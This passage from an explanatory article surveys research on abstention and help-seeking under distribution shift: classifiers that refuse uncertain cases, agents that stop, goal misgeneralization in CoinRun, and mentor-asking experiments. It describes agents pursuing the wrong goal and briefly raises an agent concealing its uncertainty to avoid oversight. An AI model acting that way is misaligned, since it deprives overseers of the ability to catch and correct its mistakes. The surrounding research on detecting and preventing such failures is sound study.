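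That fallback is sometimes a fixed answer rather than abstention. In the earlier case where only 1% of training patients had pneumonia, always answering "no pneumonia" earns 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 points per patient, which is more than abstaining earns. With these rewards, abstaining is the fallback only if no label makes up more than 80% of the training data.

### Guarantees in exchange for refusals

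A developer who has no target labels and assumes nothing about the shift can't guarantee that an informative predictor will beat chance. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that a developer with unlabelled cases from the target can guarantee few mistakes on any target inputs, if the model may refuse to answer some of them. The proof assumes that a single rule from a known family of limited flexibility determines the labels in both distributions.

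Their algorithm trains a classifier on the source data, then searches the family for a second classifier that gives the same answers on the training cases but different answers on many target cases. It abstains on the target cases where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the remaining target cases.

For example, suppose the family contains every rule of the form "ill if a blood marker is above some cut-off". In training, everyone below 40 was healthy, everyone above 60 was ill, and nobody was in between, so any cut-off between 40 and 60 fits the data. If 30% of patients at the new hospital have values in that range, the algorithm refuses nearly all of them. It still answers "ill" for a patient with a value of 200, even if no training patient had a value that high, because every cut-off that fits gives this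 answer. If the family also included rules with an upper limit, above which patients are healthy, the algorithm would refuse patients with values this high once there were enough of them.

The guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were wrong on many of the cases it answers, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. Refusals are rare on new cases from the source distribution, because rules that agree on a large training sample seldom disagree on further cases of the same kind.

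With n labelled source cases, n unlabelled target cases and a family of flexibility d (its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way), the limit is roughly

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n)

With high probability, the model makes mistakes on at most 2ε of target cases and refuses at most ε of source cases. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, these limits are 20% and 10%. With a million cases of each kind, they are about 7% and 3%. Real results may be much better, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the worst case much. Halving the limits takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much without a shift.

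The model can refuse far more often on the target than on the source. Its refusal rate there is limited only by its refusal rate on the source plus the distance between the two distributions, and if their inputs don't overlap, it may refuse every target case. The error limit also counts mistakes as a share of all target cases, including those the model refuses. If a model refuses 90% of patients and makes mistakes on 2% of all patients, a fifth of its answers are wrong. Label noise further weakens what can be guaranteed. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on 2% of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors on the target and refusals on the source will both stay below 5%.

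An experiment with handwritten letters shows why the unlabelled target cases matter. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters and built a test set in which half the images were near-identical copies of a few that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain using only source data, was wrong on 77% of the images it classified. A simple version of the new approach detected the unusual clusters of copies by comparing the training and test images, and refused to classify most of them. The researchers warn that refusals can fall mainly on groups that are rare in the training data, and recommend collecting more varied data when this happens.

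The algorithm must also find the best classifier in a family, which can take too long to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this for several simple families by letting the learner reject the target as a whole. One of their methods compares the averages of features, and of products of features, between source and target. If these differ too much, the learner rejects the target. Otherwise it outputs a classifier that, with high probability, has a low error rate on the target. The learner must nearly always accept a target whose inputs have the same distribution as the source, so it can't meet the guarantee by rejecting everything.

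However, a hospital may get no predictions for any of its patients, even if the difference that triggered the rejection was harmless. The proofs also require the training inputs to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For some more complicated families, any such learner needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Neither approach protects against concept shift. At the hospital with 10% agreement, the inputs have the same distribution as at the source, so the learner has to accept the one-feature predictor, which is wrong for 90% of patients there. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's error limit grows with λ (the best single rule's combined error at the two hospitals), and λ is 1 here.

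*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea of Goldwasser and colleagues to agents that act step by step and may stop partway through a task. The agent learns from an expert's recorded actions in the training environment. It also needs recordings of the situations the expert encountered in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. The agent continues only while all the policies in a small set, each consistent with the training record, agree on the next action. It is guaranteed to stop rarely in the training environment and, in the new one, to do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

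### A capable agent with the wrong goal

An agent can be confident about every step and still pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

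"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the training data doesn't show which goal the agent should have learned. More varied levels can resolve this ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team's paper on the same problem, reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information. The first two remedies work only if the developer thinks of moving the coin before deployment.

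### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent that had learned the wrong goal could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The helper was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent asked for the helper's action whenever its confidence in its next move fell below a threshold. This always worked better than never asking, but asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better still.

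The agent usually asked for help too late, at the right-hand wall after it had already passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that flags inputs outside a compact region learned from the training data, did about as well as random requests when applied to the agent's internal representations.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the new levels, which a developer usually couldn't do. The one that received the game's images asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and in none when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal representations asked more often when no coin was in view, mainly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent may not represent the coin at all. If so, no confidence score based on its internal state could warn that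 the coin has moved.

Plaut reports a later version of the experiment, by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the helper keeps control for the rest of the level. The simple confidence threshold was one of the two best methods in this version. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based detector did no better than choosing levels at random and asking for help at the start. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than OOD detectors usually have to detect.

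The other leading method, and the best overall, was to ask for help with a small fixed probability at every step. At 1%, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 300 in 95%. An agent that happens to hit the coin early rarely needs help, and one stuck at the wall almost certainly gets it. This method is close to what the 2024 study called random asking, so the two sets of results agree more than they seem to. In both, the confidence threshold did no better than a method that ignores the screen.

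Results from other tasks are similarly mixed. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games and simulated robot arms. Confidence thresholds clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but no method was best in more than three, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Systems trained with access to the test environment and the expert did substantially better in 10 environments, so the methods still miss much of the possible benefit. The experts were programs, and human helpers may be slower and less consistent.

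### When help is costly, late or absent

An agent could avoid every mistake by always asking for help, so Danesh and colleagues penalize it for each step that the expert controls. With their largest penalty, an agent that hands over the whole task receives about zero reward. Goel and colleagues call a policy that always stops "trivially sound but useless", and their definition excludes it by requiring that the agent rarely stop in its training environment.

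Human help is also scarce. Plaut accepts that supervisors can't keep up if each has too many agents, but replies that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision. An agent might also conceal its uncertainty to avoid oversight. Plaut intends requests for help to be part of how developers train agents, not a way to catch uncooperative ones afterwards.

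Late help is harder to deal with. In CoinRun, an agent that asks at the wall has lost only time, because the coin is still there. If reaching the wall were fatal, the best method in the later study would often ask too late. Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives. This works only if a safe option exists. A car can pull over in a blizzard, but stopping in the fast lane may be worse than driving on. The guarantee for agents that may stop covers only losses before they stop, so it doesn't establish whether stopping is safe.

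Trial and error is no use when a mistake can't be undone. If one of two actions leads to reward forever and the other to no reward forever, an agent that has to try one to find out which is which has an even chance of losing all future reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do better if it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and acts alone in situations close to ones it has seen. Over time, both its average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. In CoinRun, it would need a measure of similarity that takes the coin's position into account.

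Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. They assume that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 point in a fully familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 2 points per unit of distance from that situation, the agent can act up to a distance of 0.5 without risking a loss. Their algorithm explores cautiously near familiar situations and abstains far from them, even where acting would have earned a positive reward. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero, provided that successive situations are independent of one another.

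The simplest way for a language-model agent to abstain is to quit the task. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose results Plaut summarises, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. Another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Instructions that listed when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The study didn't include instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.
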